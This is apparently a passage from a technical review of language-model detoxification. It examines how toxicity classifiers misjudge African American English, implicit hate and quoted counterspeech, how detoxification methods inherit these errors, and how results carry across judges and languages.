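| | Harmless, kept | Harmless, flagged | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
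| Mainstream | 855 | 45 | 80 | 20 |
| Dialect | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 |

A filter that discards the flagged texts removes the same amount of toxicity from both groups but four times as much harmless text from the dialect group. Of the 260 dialect texts it discards, 69% are harmless. The gap is wider for longer replies. If a reply has five sentences and the filter checks each one separately, with the same error rates and independent errors, it lets through 77% of harmless mainstream replies but only 33% of harmless dialect replies.

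Reinforcement learning with this classifier as the reward approaches the same result, so the model learns to avoid the dialect. Steering picks up the error in another way. Dialect texts make up 68% of the flagged texts and 46% of the others, while toxic texts make up 42% and 2%. If toxicity and dialect each add a fixed vector to the activation, the mean difference is

$$\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{unflagged}} \approx 0.39\,u_{\text{toxic}} + 0.22\,u_{\text{dialect}}.$$

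A shift long enough to cancel $u_{\text{toxic}}$ completely also subtracts more than half of $u_{\text{dialect}}$, even from harmless text.

### The experiments of 2021

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for this effect in GPT-2 Medium. They tested PPLM, GeDi, DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) and best-of-10 sampling, all of which used the same Jigsaw comments as training data. They then measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets in AAE, the same tweets rewritten in White-aligned English, and tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

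Detoxification made all of these tweets harder to predict, by different amounts. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. The unmodified model's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English, and with GeDi at its strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared detoxified continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with GPT-2's own. They found the detoxified text less toxic, but its quality dropped more after AAE prompts, mostly because the text strayed from the topic. They preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after White-aligned ones.

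In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human judgement. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, with and without the documents that Perspective rated as toxic. They also tried PPLM and an output filter that samples up to four texts. Combining the strictest training filter with the output filter lowered toxicity probability from 87% to 8% on toxic RTP prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic ones.

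At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. Their average ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective's, so the detoxification was real. But the raters judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". If such a model's score drops further, it may only be writing less about gay people.

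The human ratings also didn't show the dialect gap that Perspective found. For the model with the strictest training filter, Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 22% after AAE tweets and 14% after White-aligned ones, while the average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04. The human averages come from 100 texts each and have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04, so they show no clear difference between the dialects. They also describe typical texts, whereas Perspective's figures describe the worst of 25 texts.

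This kind of bias can also have little effect on perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter has at least probability $\epsilon$ of accepting any given text, it raises the loss per token by at most $-\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$ for a text of $n$ tokens. A filter that discards each 100-token text about actresses with 99% probability would therefore raise the loss on those texts by at most 0.046 nats per token, and their perplexity by at most 5%. A small perplexity gap between groups does not rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

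### Dialect in newer reward models and steering

Some of this bias persists in reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after a rule-based translation of everything into AAE. The models picked the better answer four percentage points less often in AAE on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the mainstream versions higher scores than the AAE versions. Awkward translations may explain part of that difference, since AAE speakers rated them only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, only six models scored the mainstream version higher. These reward models score general helpfulness and safety, so the result applies more to instruction tuning than to training against a toxicity score.

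Steering can also reduce bias against a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports tests on six models, in which steering lowered the dialect bias in the models' log-probabilities by 7% to 21%, compared with 3% to 10% for a LoRA adapter. Steering also largely preserved fluency in standard English, but the steered models chose the AAE continuation of an AAE text only 50% to 66% of the time. The tests targeted dialect bias rather than toxicity, so it remains unknown whether a developer could add such a vector to a detoxification vector without bringing back some toxicity. The large steering comparisons on RTP and TET give only one toxicity figure per model, so readers cannot compare results across dialects.

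### When one classifier both controls and scores

If the classifier in the example above also grades the filtered texts, it reports no toxicity, although 20 toxic texts remain in each group. A second judge that also misses a fifth of toxic texts would find 16 of the 20 if its errors were independent of the first judge's, but none if it missed the same texts. A useful second judge therefore needs different training data.

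TIDE, the method that adjusts the prompt's embeddings, is a clear case. It revises a prompt until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5, and the main test then counts texts that Perspective scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias report these results for GPT-2 Large on the challenging RTP prompts, with three continuations each at a temperature of 0.1:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic text (%) | Perplexity |
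|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.591 | 63.9 | 4.1 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| RAD, $\beta = 75$ | 0.159 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| RAD, $\beta = 100$ | 0.134 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

TIDE leads by a wide margin on the measure that matches its stopping rule. On expected maximum toxicity, it is level with RAD at $\beta = 75$ and behind DeStein, though its text has lower perplexity than theirs. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that the matching measure favors TIDE. When they rescored the texts with Detoxify, TIDE's were still less toxic than its rivals' at similar perplexity. This makes the result more credible, but Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw comments and may share some of Perspective's errors.

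The PPO adapter in the LinEAS comparison, whose reward came from the test classifier, never had such a check. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) suggests that a large lead can persist under other judges. It compares standard PPO with versions that select which training updates to apply, and detoxifies GPT-Neo, an English model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its main judge is a hate-speech detector built for Danish, but the researchers also rescored continuations of 500 prompts with the reward model and two English classifiers. When the updates were selected by expected reward, the selective versions beat standard PPO under all four judges, though the size of the lead varied. One version had about a quarter of standard PPO's toxicity according to the Danish detector and about a tenth according to the English classifiers.

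Rankings of systems with close scores are less stable across judges. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a competition to rewrite toxic sentences politely in 15 languages. The system came first in several languages on the automatic score, but third in both groups of languages when the judge was a language model trained on human preferences. The scores also measure similarity of meaning, so the order may have changed for reasons other than toxicity.

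### From English to other languages

Preference tuning in English can reduce toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models with DPO on the 24,576 English pairs from the earlier GPT-2 study and tested them with toxic prompts in 17 languages. For mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the average toxicity probability fell from 47% to 4%, while perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7. Toxicity probability fell from 64% to 20% for Llama 3 8B and from 57% to 23% for Aya-23 8B. These larger models may have improved less because the team trained only small adapters for them.

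The reduction probably transfers between languages because they share neurons. In mGPT, toxic prompts in different languages activated the same neurons, whose value vectors promote toxic words in several languages, and training in English suppressed these neurons. The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues found that a test developers can run before training predicted how well the reduction would transfer. The test measures how often a sentence's activations are closest to those of its own translation.

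Supervised fine-tuning transfers much less reliably. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Aya Expanse 8B on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time and scored its continuations of toxic sentences in seven languages. The average toxicity score, initially 23 out of 100, fell to about 13 after training on Spanish and 14 after German, but rose to 33 after Hindi and 25 after English. Training on English raised the score from 22 to 35 in Russian and slightly in English too, so the method was weak even without transfer between languages. The model also saw few examples, and no toxic ones.

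For steering, the closest evidence concerns refusal. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal directions carry over between English and Chinese in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. LiSeCo's Spanish test changed the language of the output and did not involve toxicity. The shared neurons in mGPT make it plausible that a toxicity vector fitted in English would work in other languages, especially those whose sentences the model aligns well with English. Filters based on word weights lack this advantage, because TRACE's weight for "idiot" does not affect the Spanish word for it.

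Both multilingual fine-tuning studies measured toxicity only with Perspective. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. It is therefore safer to compare a model's scores before and after training within one language than to compare German scores with Spanish ones.

Newer judges are also unreliable in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models (language models trained to detect harmful text). The test cases pair hateful sentences with harmless ones that look similar, such as the same slur used in an attack and in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages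 but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A judge near chance is useless as a filter because it discards nearly the same proportion of harmless and hateful texts. It can still look fair if researchers report only false alarms, because a system that flags almost nothing in a language also raises few false alarms there.

### Hostility without offensive words, and offensive words without hostility

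A sentence can be hostile without containing a rude word, for example if it claims that a group is poor because its members don't value education. Hartmann and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that Perspective systematically misses such statements. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it cannot detect hostility that comes later.

This makes some good results hard to interpret. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran DExperts on GPT-2 Small with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities that mostly avoid slurs. Perspective rated 98.5% of the continuations as safe, but it may have missed some toxic ones, and the test did not run the unmodified model on these prompts.

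*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses a judge better suited to implied toxicity, a version of RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen. On non-toxic RTP prompts, Pythia 1B had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.35 without intervention, 0.31 with a word filter, 0.23 with DPO and 0.18 with RAD. The paper's own method, which estimates how much each training example contributes to toxicity, reached 0.17. Methods developed against open toxicity therefore seem to reduce implied toxicity too, although the drop could come from fewer ordinary insults, which also appear in RTP continuations and which this judge may flag as well.

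Steering has had mixed results on implied hate. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of CausalDetox on a dataset of implicit hate speech. For Llama 3 8B, steering 18 heads gave a toxicity score of 0.26 and a fluency rating of 1.44 out of 2. Steering 72 heads at double strength lowered toxicity to 0.10 but fluency to 0.31. The trade-off was better for Vicuna 7B, where raising the number of heads from 10 to 36 lowered toxicity from 0.18 to 0.14 with no loss of fluency. Detoxify, which they used to judge toxicity, was trained mostly on open toxicity, so these scores may miss implied hate.

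Classifiers can also make the opposite error, flagging people who quote abuse to report, translate or refute it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful statements and on expert replies that quote some of their words to contradict them. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 flagged 9% and missed 20%. GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies more than three times as often when it had failed to recognise the words as a quotation, and prompts that explained the difference between using words and quoting them reduced the errors.

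*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports that removing quoted passages and slurs from replies to hate speech hardly changed their toxicity scores, so quotation doesn't fully explain those scores. Much of that counterspeech was probably rude itself.

A judge that follows written instructions can at least have an explicit rule about quotation. The policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts coded hostility as toxic and exempts direct quotes used for analysis. *ToxiFrench* (2025) distinguishes between quoting with approval, without approval and with an unclear stance. Some cases can't be decided from the text alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is harmless from a sibling planning a surprise but alarming from an unknown adult.

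### Which failures a new judge can repair

If only the scores are wrong, researchers can rescore the saved texts without changing the model. If the judge also controls the output, the fix depends on the method.

Rejection sampling, best-of-$n$ and TIDE are the easiest filters to correct because they call a judge directly and can use a new one from the next request on. GeDi, DExperts, FUDGE and RAD use guides trained on the old labels, so the developer has to retrain the guide but not the base model. TRACE needs only new word weights, but it ignores context, so it can't detect quotations whichever judge is used.

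With steering, a new judge has no effect on the model until the developer refits the probe or map on new labels. Refitting is quick, and the base model keeps its ability to use the dialect. In the example with two dialects, the developer could also use the same share of dialect text in the toxic and non-toxic examples, which would remove the dialect term from the mean difference even if some labels were still wrong. Refitting cannot help if quotation and abuse aren't linearly separable in the activations at the chosen layer. LiSeCo agreed only weakly with an outside classifier even though its probes were accurate, so the generated text is worth checking after every refit.

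Fine-tuned models need retraining, preferably from the original weights. A developer can replace a LoRA adapter with a newly trained one, or relabel the pairs and repeat DPO. With reinforcement learning, continuing from the faulty model is slower because it rarely produces the replies that the new reward should encourage. If the old reward cut the share of dialect replies from 10% to 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 samples contains about one. Developers also have to refit any steering probe after such training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found, in a single run with Gemma 3 1B, that even new probes detected toxicity less well after DPO with a classifier's labels.

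The hardest errors to undo arise before any of these methods is applied. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining text. In Welbl and colleagues' web corpus, African American English made up only 0.07% of documents even before such filtering. A model trained on little text in a dialect needs further training on it, whichever judge is used to evaluate the output.
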